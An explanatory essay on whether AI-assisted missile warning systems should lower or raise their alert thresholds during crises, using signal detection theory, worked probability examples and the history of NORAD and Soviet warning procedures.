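# Should AI alert thresholds shift during periods of heightened tension?

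## How missile warning works and what an alert threshold is

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and gives leaders evidence on whether their country is under attack. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, and China is building up its own. Each system has an alert threshold, the strength of evidence at which the equipment or the crew reports a possible attack. When the threshold is low, faint or ambiguous signals produce alerts, most of which are false. Raising it makes false alerts rarer, but the system may then report a real attack later or not at all.

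Software already sorts much of the sensor data, and newer artificial intelligence (AI) methods could let it move the threshold as conditions change. People disagree about whether the threshold should move when two nuclear-armed states come close to war, and much of the disagreement depends on how a signal becomes a decision.

### From a launch to a command post

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces a signal step by step through the American warning system. The United States has since upgraded much of the hardware, but the steps still applied well enough for Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) to build their own model on them in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*.

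An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for the first several hundred seconds of flight, and infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust. Within about 30 seconds, a first report flags a possible launch. Over the next minute and a half, the satellite's ground station adds a probable launch point and a direction. Once the main engines burn out, the exhaust is much harder for the sensors to see. The missile then releases its warheads, which coast up to about 1,000 kilometres and fall back, and large ground radars must track them.

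The next step, discrimination, is to separate a missile attack from everything else that is hot or moving. Computers take about half a minute to label the event a threat or no threat, based largely on where the object seems to be heading. People then check the label, which in Marsh's account happens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. One centre there calls the sensor sites to confirm the launch. Another compares the object with a catalogue of satellites and debris in orbit, which listed more than 4,000 objects in 1985. Others report on solar activity and on intelligence, such as notice of a scheduled missile test.

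Meanwhile, satellites and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles send data simultaneously to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its underground alternate, and Strategic Air Command in Omaha, whose nuclear role passed to Strategic Command in 1992. The other radars send data only to NORAD, which analyses it and forwards the results.

Sunlight reflecting off cloud can resemble rocket exhaust in the infrared, as it did in the Soviet false alert of 1983, but it produces no radar echo. The American system therefore uses two physically different kinds of sensor to detect the same launch, a practice known as dual phenomenology. The radar detection comes after the satellite evaluation. Marsh put the gap at three to seven minutes, or longer if the missile flies a flat, low path that keeps it out of the radar's view.

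### The conference ladder

Once a signal passes the first alert threshold, a duty officer at any of the four posts can call a missile display conference, in which the officers compare their data and ask the ground sites for theirs. If a site's display agrees with NORAD's, the NORAD commander calls a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can start precautions such as preparing bombers for take-off. The highest level is the missile attack conference, which includes the president.

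The NORAD commander rates confidence in the assessment as high if more than one family of sensors has confirmed the launch and low if only one has. Barrett and colleagues place confirmation by a second sensor earlier, as a condition for calling the threat assessment conference. Marsh allows the conference to begin when one family of sensors has detected a launch and the radars are still searching.

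Few events reach the higher levels of review. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD counted 17,796 routine missile display conferences, 999 conferences to evaluate a possible threat, six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. The annual number of possible-threat conferences rose every year, from 43 to 255. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's revised criteria for convening a conference. Only the increase in Soviet testing was a change in missile activity, while the other two factors changed how readily the system reported events.

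### The minutes available

A land-based missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A missile from a submarine off the American coast takes about 9 to 12 minutes, so checks that fit comfortably within the longer flight take up nearly all of the shorter one. Marsh's estimates assume flights of 30 and 12 minutes and allow for the time to encrypt, send, verify and carry out a launch order. Marsh put that time at three minutes in an exercise and closer to six with real shock and confusion.

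| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor confirms, minutes after launch | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| President's time if the launch order takes 3 minutes | 17 to 21 minutes | 0 to 3 minutes |
| President's time if the launch order takes 6 minutes | 14 to 18 minutes | none |

These are one analyst's figures for the forces of 1985, and the conferences would use up some of that time. Barrett and colleagues estimated a similar range of decision times, from about half an hour in an optimistic case to effectively zero. For a submarine attack, requiring confirmation from a second sensor can therefore mean losing the option to launch before impact.

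### Thresholds, errors and probabilities

A household smoke alarm has most of the features that matter here. It sounds when the smoke passes a set level, which is its alert threshold. If it sounds over burnt toast, that is a false alarm, an alert with no fire. If it stays silent through a fire, that is a miss. Lower the level, and toast sets it off more often while fewer fires escape it. Marsh argued that a warning system likewise cannot reduce one error without increasing the other, which is true so long as the detector stays the same. A better detector, perhaps one that measures heat as well, can reduce both. Sensitivity, in the sense that matters for warning, is this power to separate fires from everything else, wherever the threshold sits. (Doctors use the word more narrowly, for the share of real cases that a test catches.)

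Suppose the alarm sounds in 90 of every 100 fires and on 1 of every 100 evenings without a fire. The sound is then 90 times more probable if there is a fire than if there is none, and that number is the likelihood ratio. How worried the householder should be also depends on the prior, the probability of a fire before the alarm went off. If fires break out on one evening in 10,000, the posterior, meaning the probability once the alarm has been taken into account, is still below 1 per cent. Now let the house next door be burning, so that the prior is 1 in 10. The same sound from the same device gives a posterior of about 91 per cent. The rule behind both results is short:

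posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the second case that is 1 to 9, multiplied by 90, or 10 to 1.

Missile warning also combines a prior with a likelihood ratio, and the two come from different sources. Strategic warning, which informs the prior, is mostly political and military intelligence that an attack may be coming, such as reports of a mobilisation, an ultimatum, or submarines leaving port in unusual numbers. Tactical warning, which supplies the likelihood ratio, is sensor evidence that an attack is under way. The terms are used loosely, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) places early-warning systems under strategic warning.

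"False alarm" is also ambiguous, because warnings are assessed in several stages, each with its own alert threshold. Marsh used the term only for false displays that reached a threat assessment conference, which gives six in seven years. An earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which Marsh criticised, counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat, which gives hundreds.

The action threshold is separate from the alert threshold. It is the confidence at which a commander or leader responds, and it depends on the response. A householder will check the kitchen for a fire on weaker evidence than would justify flooding the house. In the American system, the commander of the bomber force could order aircraft into the air to protect them once NORAD had determined that an attack was coming, and could later call them back. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and only the president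 can order its launch. In principle, a military could therefore report earlier in a crisis without becoming readier to fire.

### Launch on warning, launch under attack and ride-out

States can set part of the action threshold in advance, as policy. Under ride-out, a country absorbs the attack before deciding whether to retaliate, and relies on forces that will survive, such as submarines at sea. Other policies call for firing before the incoming warheads land, and many writers call all of these "launch on warning". Marsh and Barrett et al. distinguish them by the evidence required, using "launch on warning" for acting on one type of sensor, satellite or radar, and "launch under attack" for waiting for both.

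Marsh estimated how much a second sensor reduces the risk of accidental war. There were six serious false alarms in about six years, or about one a year. Under a policy of launch on warning, a president could therefore face a plausible false attack every year, and accidental war would follow if the president believed it. Under a policy of launch under attack, two false alarms on different sensors would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time a launch order takes. For land-based missiles, the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one false alarm a year, the chance of that is about 0.00005, so the expected wait is about 19,000 years.

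That figure is less reliable than the reasoning behind it, because the calculation assumes peacetime and treats false alarms as independent. In the six cases it starts from, however, the false display was at NORAD, and the sensor sites' screens showed no launch. A fault after the point where the data streams meet can make it look as if two sensors have detected a launch as easily as one. These errors were caught by calling the sites.

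Barrett and colleagues assumed that the United States and Russia rely on launch under attack in normal times and change to launch on warning in a crisis. If so, both countries already lower a threshold when tension rises. They noted that analysts dispute this assumption and suggested that military planners may deliberately encourage the uncertainty. Su and colleagues argue that a state may also adopt one of these quicker postures to keep its deterrent credible if it fears that an AI-equipped rival could destroy its forces in a first strike.

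### What AI does in warning systems now

Whether missile warning already uses AI depends on what counts as AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) includes rule-based programs, in which developers write out every condition by hand. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear command since the Cold War. SIPRI (2024) described early-warning systems that use such rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then send the result to human operators for validation. Nuclear-armed states were mostly still exploring or planning to use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from examples, though secrecy severely limits what outsiders can know. An engineer can read the conditions for an alert directly from a rule-based program, but a machine-learning classifier typically gives each signal a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers a report.

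The public picture had changed little by late 2026. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, described American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. According to the Pakistani newspaper The News (2026), SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes AI in nuclear command systems as probably limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) sounds more alarmed, but it covers a wider range of uses, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support around the nuclear forces. Both accounts can be right, because AI that never handles satellite data could still change how likely leaders think an attack is, and so how they interpret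 a warning.

Planned uses of AI go further. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Work by the contractor Northrop Grumman bears more directly on the alert threshold. In 2024 it was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. China's government listed strategic early warning among the capabilities it is developing in a November 2025 white paper. Saalman also found Chinese work, dating from 2015, on deep learning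 that combines data from several radars. India's official publications say almost nothing about AI in nuclear systems.

Other uses are only proposals. Agahi describes software that would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and software that would look for odd patterns in sensor readings to detect faulty instruments. The second seems the safer choice, given how often equipment failure has caused false alarms. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that faster pattern recognition could give leaders more time, but warns that peacetime data differ from crisis data and that very little nuclear crisis data exists to learn from. Su and colleagues share that worry.

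Official promises mostly concern the action threshold. In June 2025 SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as explicitly committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024, although China's white paper a year later returned to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapons systems". The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes a little further by keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. The Trump administration published no review in 2025, but Saalman notes that it has not explicitly overturned the commitment, and Cotton repeated it in his testimony. None of these plans or promises describes or rules out a system that moves an alert threshold as tension rises.

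### Two arguments about tension

The argument for lowering the alert threshold in a crisis is that an attack is more likely then, so the same satellite signal is more likely to be real. Waiting for better evidence could leave a country too little time to protect its forces. The argument for raising the threshold is that a false alarm that a phone call would resolve in peacetime might lead to war during a crisis. Leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm, and an adversary who notices their precautions may mistake them for preparations to strike.

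## The threshold that minimises expected loss, and what tension does to it

Both arguments weigh probabilities against losses, so a single formula can express them and show what each side has to believe. The formula comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) dates the idea of plotting a detector's errors against its threshold to the Second World War, and post-war radar research and then psychology built on it.

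### From a table of losses to a rule

Marsh drew a square of four boxes for the decision to retaliate, with attack or no attack across the top and counterstrike or no counterstrike down the side. The same square serves for any alarm. Put a loss in each box, in lives or in any other unit:

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | a | b |
| No alarm | c | d |

Only the differences within a column affect the choice. When there is no attack, sounding the alarm adds a loss of b − d, which is F, the added loss from a false alarm. When there is an attack, staying silent adds c − a, which is M, the added loss from a miss. M is easy to overestimate because many people would die in a nuclear attack even with an alarm. Those deaths are in both a and c, so they cancel, and M includes only the harm that an alarm would have prevented.

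Now let q be the posterior. The alarm saves M with probability q and wastes F with probability 1 − q, so it is worth sounding when

qM > (1 − q)F, which rearranges to q > F / (F + M).

Replace the posterior odds with the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, write p for the prior, and the same rule is in terms of sensor evidence:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give this formula for diagnoses of every kind, from cancer to cracks in aircraft wings. They credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for electronic signals in 1954. They add that someone who cannot put a figure on each loss can use the ratio of the losses instead.

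If sleeping through a fire is a hundred times worse than getting up for nothing, F/M is 1/100, and the householder in the earlier example should get up once the chance of fire passes about 1 per cent. When the smoke alarm sounds, the chance of fire is just below that threshold on an ordinary evening and well above it when the house next door is burning.

The prior appears only in the second version of the rule, so a rise in tension reduces the sensor evidence needed to reach a given level of belief. It does not change the level of belief that justifies the alarm, which depends only on F and M. The claim that a commander should act on less certainty in a crisis is therefore a claim about losses, and a higher chance of attack does not support it. However, losses alone cannot determine how much evidence to require. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply the theory to a debate among philosophers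 about how much evidence a scientist should demand, conclude that nobody can set a threshold on evidence without knowing the base rate, which is the prior.

### A worked example

Imagine a detector that boils each day's sensor data down to one score. On days without an attack, the scores follow a normal curve (the familiar bell shape) centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. On the day of an attack they follow a curve of the same shape centred on 6. At a score of x the likelihood ratio is then e^(6x − 18). It equals 1 at a score of 3, halfway between the two centres, and each further point multiplies it by about 400. Setting it equal to the right-hand side of the rule and taking logarithms gives the cutoff, the score at which the alarm should sound:

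cutoff = 3 + (1/6) × ln[((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)].

Suppose first that F and M are equal, so that the alarm should sound when attack is more likely than not. Assume the prior probability of attack is one in a million per day in calm times, or about one in 2,700 over a year, and one in a thousand per day in a crisis, or about 2 per cent over three weeks.

| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, per day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
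| Likelihood ratio required | 999,999 | 999 |
| Cutoff | 5.30 | 4.15 |
| False alarms per day without an attack | 5.7 in 100 million | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| Share of attacks missed | 24% | 3% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 93% | 98% |

Lowering the cutoff by a little over one standard deviation makes false alarms 290 times as frequent. Each alarm is still slightly more likely to be real than before, because attacks have become a thousand times as likely.

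Tension favours a higher threshold if it raises F/M. If a false alarm is a thousand times worse, relative to a miss, in the crisis than it was in calm, the two effects of tension cancel. The required likelihood ratio goes back up to 999,000 and the best cutoff to 5.30, the same as in peacetime. A smaller rise in F/M favours a cutoff below 5.30, and a larger rise favours one above it.

How far the cutoff should move also depends on the detector. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, point out that the best cutoff moves closer to neutral as the detector gets better at separating the two cases. If the curves were ten standard deviations apart, the cutoff would still shift with the prior, but the detector would miss fewer than one attack in 5,000 at either setting, so there would be little reason to argue over the choice. If the curves were only three apart, the detector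 would miss about 99.9 per cent of attacks in calm times and 79 per cent in the crisis under the rule, because almost every alarm it could raise would be false. Large disagreements over where to set the threshold are therefore partly a result of mediocre sensors.

Real systems also fail in ways that no bell curve describes. The imaginary detector would raise a false alarm once in about 48,000 years at the calm setting and once in 165 years at the crisis setting, whereas Marsh counted about one serious false alarm a year at NORAD. *Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT, recounts how a training tape left in place by accident in November 1979 put first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles on NORAD's screens. No cutoff screens out an event like that, because it produces a top score.

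Such faults limit the likelihood ratio. If a fault makes the screens show a convincing attack about one day in 365, a convincing picture can be at most 365 times as probable on the day of an attack as on any other day. In calm periods, with a prior of one in a million, the probability of an attack given that picture is one in 2,700. In the crisis, it is 27 per cent. A president would be right to worry much more in the second case, although if F equals M, neither probability justifies an alarm.

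Suppose that a call to the radar and satellite sites exposes 99 of every 100 such faults and never contradicts a real attack. If the sites confirm the picture, the odds of a real attack rise a hundredfold, which brings its probability to about 3.5 per cent in calm and 97 per cent in the crisis. No change to the cutoff helps as much, so the rest of the argument depends heavily on how many minutes are available for calls.

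### The cost of a wrong prior

Everything above assumes that the prior probability of attack is known. In practice, a person or program has to estimate it from political news and intelligence, with few past cases to learn from. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American nuclear command system, notes that probabilities based on so little evidence may be fuzzy, and asks how a prudent decision-maker should allow for that when an accidental nuclear attack is possible.

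If the system assumes the chance of attack is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million, it applies the crisis cutoff of 4.15 in calm conditions. It then catches 97 per cent of attacks instead of 76, but there are hardly any attacks to catch, and false alarms are 290 times as frequent. The share of alarms that are real falls from 93 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. The designers meant a signal that only just clears the cutoff to indicate an even chance of attack, but here the chance is one in a thousand. A crew that trusted the designers' figure would overestimate the chance of attack about 500-fold.

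The opposite error is to assume that the probability of an attack is one in a million when it is one in a thousand. Alarms are then almost never false, but the detector misses 24 per cent of attacks when it could have missed 3 per cent.

Treating calm as crisis multiplies the expected loss by 55 relative to the best possible threshold for that day, while treating crisis as calm multiplies it by 5. In absolute terms, however, treating crisis as calm adds about twelve times as much expected loss per day, because much more is at stake when an attack is a real possibility. As a rough test, when F equals M, a scheme that moves the threshold with tension beats leaving it at the calm setting if it produces fewer than about twelve false crisis days for every true one. If F is a hundred times M in both conditions, the limit is about eight.

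That allows few false alarms in practice, because true crises are rare. Barrett and colleagues' model assumes a most likely rate of one US-Russian crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, and they counted only the Cuban missile crisis as a certain case. At that rate, a scheme could declare perhaps five false crisis days a year before it did more harm than good. A program that scans the news and raises an alarm in every month of bad relations would soon use up those five days.

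Wrong estimates of the losses do the same kind of damage, but it is harder to notice. In a simulation by Lynn and Barrett, a decision-maker who misjudges the payoffs settles on too neutral a cutoff and gains points more slowly over a thousand trials. They also show that tuning for accuracy does not solve the problem. In one of their test environments, a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost 1. The most accurate cutoff was right 84 per cent of the time and earned 7.1 points a trial, while a stricter one was right 82 per cent of the time and earned 7.5. A warning classifier with high accuracy may therefore have its threshold in the wrong place.

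### What tension does to the losses

F and M depend on the response, so Swets and colleagues apply two or three thresholds to one probability estimate, each with its own response. In their mammography example, a chance of cancer above 5 per cent might be enough for a repeat scan or a biopsy. Lowering that threshold to 2 per cent would find 15 more of every 100 cancers and give false alarms to 30 more of every 100 women without cancer.

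The table below applies the rule to three responses to a missile warning, using the priors from the worked example. The loss ratios are invented to show how the rule behaves, and readers can substitute their own.

| Response | F/M | Posterior required | Likelihood ratio required in calm | In crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in staff and start checks | 1/10,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Send bombers away from their bases | 1/10 | 9% | 100,000 | 100 |
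| Launch missiles | 100 | 99% | 100 million | 100,000 |

**A staffing alert** means some lost sleep and overtime, but it adds minutes for checking, which are the scarcest thing in the system. Tension barely changes the loss from a false alert or a missed one, though weeks of alerts will tire a crew. Nearly all of the shift in the threshold therefore comes from the prior. In the crisis column the required likelihood ratio is below 1, so the prior alone justifies the alert, and the extra people should be on duty before any sensor has detected anything.

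**Dispersing bombers** is a harder case, because tension increases the harm from doing it by mistake. In calm periods, a needless dispersal wastes fuel, risks accidents and causes embarrassment. In a crisis, an adversary may take the aircraft for the start of an attack. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, treat this as the main danger, since a false alarm that sends up the bombers could lead the other side to launch on warning. The right threshold therefore depends on a guess about how the other side would interpret the dispersal. If the risk of misinterpretation makes F ten times larger, the required likelihood ratio rises from 100 to 1,000 in the crisis. A screen like the one in 1979, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most 365 before anyone telephones, would justify dispersal at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

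M for the bombers depends on what else would survive. Losing them on the ground is a disaster if they are the only forces that could hit back, but a smaller loss if submarines are at sea.

Careless use of the formula does the most harm when the decision is whether to launch. Standley and colleagues, at the US National Defense University, use two centuries of war records to estimate that the NATO countries face about an 8.8 per cent chance of attack each year, and multiply that chance by the deaths such wars have caused. They conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate can justify launching on warning if the retaliation has no limit. They find that launching becomes rational at a likelihood ratio of little more than 6 if satellites could confirm that only ten missiles were coming, each able to kill at most a million people.

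Their first conclusion is sound, but the second overstates M because it counts the deaths from the attack as a consequence of doing nothing. Firing back does not stop warheads already in the air, so, as Montoya and Kemp point out, the number of detonations on United States soil is the same whether the country retaliates before or after them. For a launch, M is only the difference between retaliating with the full arsenal and retaliating with the weapons left after the attack.

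They then simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos to estimate how many missiles would survive. The four attacks ranged from one warhead per silo to every deployed Russian ballistic missile, and each was run 10,000 times. They assumed that every Russian missile worked and that no warhead's explosion disturbed another. Even so, about 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and about 102 the largest, besides roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines and hundreds more for the bombers. On their assumptions, 300 of the 400 silo missiles would be aimed at Russian nuclear forces, most of which would already have fired. The remaining targets need about 100 warheads, roughly the number that survive the largest attack, so M, measured in weapons per target, is close to zero. As M shrinks, F/(F + M) approaches 1, and when M reaches zero no probability short of certainty justifies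 a launch.

The count covers silos but leaves out the people and communications needed to order the reply. Barrett and colleagues note that fear of what a first strike would do to command and control was one reason both sides built the capability to launch before impact. A president who expected to lose the ability to give the order would rightly put M much higher than the missile count suggests. The American government's position is somewhere in between. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review states that the United States does not rely on launch under attack for a credible response, yet the country keeps the capability. Records posted by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains declassified documents, show that insiders such as the White House adviser William Odom attacked the policy, many of them for its risk of accidental war. One administration after another still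 stood by it.

The link between vulnerable forces and a low threshold is old. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, tabulated the payoffs to the United States and the Soviet Union when each chooses to strike or wait. He used them to derive the "critical risk", the probability of enemy attack above which striking looks better than waiting. It is the same fraction, F/(F + M), where F is the loss from striking an opponent who would have waited and M is the loss from waiting while the opponent strikes.

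As an invented example, suppose continued peace is worth 100 to a government, striking first 20, striking at the same moment as the enemy 10, and being struck first 0. F is then 80, M is 10, and the critical risk is 89 per cent. If the government is losing a limited war and its allies are drifting away, the peace on offer might be worth only 40. F then falls to 20 and the critical risk to 67 per cent, even though there is no new evidence of an attack. If the government's forces are also so exposed that being struck first is 70 points worse, M rises to 80 and the critical risk falls to 20 per cent. Ellsberg warned that a state in that position might find it rational to strike on highly ambiguous signs of attack, of the kind any warning system occasionally produces.

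So tension can lower F for a launch by making leaders despair of the alternative, though it has the opposite effect on F for a dispersal. Tension can also raise or lower M. A hostile submarine moving closer to the coast raises M by leaving less time to act. Protecting the force, for example by putting submarines to sea or bombers in the air, lowers M. Ellsberg recommended such measures because they raise the critical risk and make a mistake less likely. A government that has spent the first days of a crisis protecting its forces therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence before a launch than it did when the crisis began.

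### Lowering, raising, holding

When tension does not change the losses, the formula strongly supports lowering the threshold. In the worked example, a system that keeps its peacetime cutoff in a real crisis misses one attack in four instead of one in thirty, and its expected loss is five times as high. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) uses the attack on Pearl Harbor to argue for warning on a low probability. In its model, an analyst can alert the decision-maker now or wait for another signal, and compares the fixed loss from an alert with the loss from warning too late for the planned response. The last radio signals attributed to the Japanese carriers came on 26 November 1941, and for days American analysts wrote that nothing indicated the fleet had left home waters. The model treats the silence as evidence, because carriers on their way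 to a raid would be expected to keep quiet, and it includes a small chance that the listening stations were at fault. The probability of an attack on any one target stayed fairly low, but the losses from a surprise were large enough that this reasoning could have been useful to those in command.

The example suits a staffing alert but is a poor guide to anything riskier. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the crisis will eventually end in an attack, so an alert in their model can be premature but never false. They also assign an alert the same loss whether or not an attack is coming. Both assumptions did little harm in the case of December 1941, because a fleet that put to sea for nothing would have lost only some training. But nuclear crises have all ended without an attack, and an alert that frightens the other side can help cause one.

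The case for raising the threshold therefore depends on F/M growing faster than the odds of attack. The thousandfold growth required is less implausible than it sounds. For a nuclear alert, most of F is the small chance that a false alert leads to war, multiplied by the loss from that war. If that chance is one in ten million in calm periods, when officers make some calls and resume normal duties, and one in ten thousand when leaders already expect an attack, F has risen a thousandfold.

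The model by Barrett and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a crisis raises the risk. They put the chance of inadvertent war at about 2 per cent a year, and at about 1 per cent if leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times. About half of the risk therefore falls in crises, which on their figures take up well under a hundredth of the time, and the risk on a crisis day is several hundred times that on a calm one. False alarms arrive at the same rate in both conditions in this model, so the whole increase comes from how people respond to them.

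A several-hundredfold increase is close to the thousandfold rise in the prior in the worked example, which would give little reason to prefer either raising or lowering the threshold. But the estimate is weak evidence. The results range from 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, and part of the increase comes from the model's assumption that a crisis brings a switch to launch on warning. That part would shrink if the standard for a launch did not change. Since the model leaves out misses, it also cannot show that a higher alert threshold would be better overall. The argument for raising the threshold is strongest where an alert leads almost automatically to visible military moves or a decision by the president, and much weaker where an alert leads only to phone calls.

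The case for holding the threshold fixed is that nobody knows the prior to within a factor of ten, and F/M is no better known. If tension raises both, they move the cutoff in opposite directions by amounts nobody can measure, and a system that tries to follow them may do little more than add noise to its threshold. Swets and colleagues describe an alternative goal that avoids the problem, which is to fix the highest false-alarm rate anyone will tolerate and catch as many attacks as that rate allows. The cutoff then has no reason to change with political tension, so crews know from one month to the next what an alert means. The commander, who also reads the news, can weigh the tension alongside the sensor report without wondering whether the report already includes it. Swets and colleagues warn that counting one piece of information twice artificially doubles its weight, which can easily happen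 when a threshold drops on bad news and the resulting report goes to leaders who have heard the same news.

On Kaivanto and Steel's argument, however, a fixed threshold still involves a judgement about the base rate, because keeping the cutoff at 5.30 in a crisis assumes that F/M has risen about as much as the odds of attack. For a launch by a state with well-protected forces, this assumption does little harm, because M is so small that the threshold should be near certainty whether or not there is a crisis. For a staffing alert, the assumption is a poor one, because F hardly changes. Dispersal is the contested case. The best a designer can do there may be to work out the range in which the right threshold could lie and pick the detector that does well across all of it, which is roughly what *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends for classifiers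 in general.

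## How warning centres have changed their rules in crises

Warning centres adjusted their standards to political tension decades before anyone proposed that software should do it. NORAD did this by treating intelligence about Soviet intentions as if it came from a third kind of sensor.

### NORAD's two-of-three rule

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a leading critic of quick-launch postures, wrote in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. A positive indication from any two was enough for a high-confidence assessment, the kind that brings the president into a conference. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote the passage in *Appendix and Supplement*, the companion to their model.

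In calm times the intelligence does not point to an attack, so both kinds of sensor have to report one. In a crisis the intelligence may point to an attack before any sensor has detected anything, and then one sensor is enough, without anyone having to order the change. Blair worried that high tension and one false alarm could together convince NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

The rule is sound in letting strategic warning reduce the sensor evidence needed, because such warning raises the prior probability of attack. Its weakness is that it gives strategic warning the same weight as a second sensor. With the priors from the earlier worked example (one in a million per day in calm and one in a thousand in a crisis) and a convincing false picture on one day in 365, one sensor reporting in a crisis gives a 27 per cent probability of attack. Marsh estimates the chance that a second,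 independent false alarm would overlap the first at about 0.00005, so confirmation by another sensor multiplies the odds of attack by up to 20,000. At that upper limit, two sensors reporting in calm times give a probability of about 88 per cent, yet NORAD would have called both assessments high confidence. They would deserve the same label only if a second sensor multiplied the odds by about 1,000, as the intelligence does in this example. Faults common to both sensors could reduce its value that far, but then neither assessment would rise above 27 per cent.

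NORAD also worried that saboteurs or jamming might have caused an unexplained sensor failure. Blair wrote that in a nuclear crisis, NORAD treated such a failure as a positive indication of attack. Intelligence pointing to an attack, combined with a failed radar, could therefore give NORAD high confidence that an attack was under way even when nobody had detected a missile.

An attacker has good reason to blind the sensors first, but equipment also fails often. Barrett and colleagues found that outages were about as frequent as NORAD's conferences on possible threats, which ran from 43 to 255 a year. At those rates an outage occurs on somewhere between one day in nine and one day in two, so an outage is at most nine times as likely on a day of attack as on an ordinary day. Even with the crisis prior, the probability of attack after an outage stays below 1 per cent. NORAD meant only unexplained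 outages, which are rarer and so are stronger evidence of attack, but most outages are unexplained in the first minutes.

The evidence for these rules is Blair's description. Marsh's thesis neither confirms nor contradicts it, because Marsh assumed peacetime throughout.

### Soviet and Russian rules

Barrett and colleagues found partial equivalents on the Russian side in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001), a reference volume edited by Pavel Podvig. In a crisis, commanders could put the nuclear forces on high alert and move the control system from regular duty to combat mode. The satellite signal might then matter less than usual, and the warning system could send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone. In that case, the criteria for identifying a target could be somewhat stricter and the tracking time somewhat longer, a safeguard missing from Blair's account of NORAD. Russian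 doctrine also allowed leaders to consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command system.

Lowering the standard for raising an alarm did not lower the standard for launching. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the Soviet Union did not rely on launch on warning. In peacetime its launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. After a validated alarm, the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The participants could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. A false alarm produces no detonations, so the worst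 it could normally cause was a preliminary command.

Podvig gives practical reasons for this choice. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet force. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had almost no time to decide on warning alone, and satellites would not have given them much more. It also needed few launchers to survive an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to retaliate while an attack was under way, but this too normally depended on detecting detonations, a stricter test than the two-sensor standard that Marsh calls launch under attack.

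A Soviet reserve command post could order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed letting it do so automatically during a "threatening period", after telling the adversary that the automatic mode was on. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and according to Podvig the system never operated that way.

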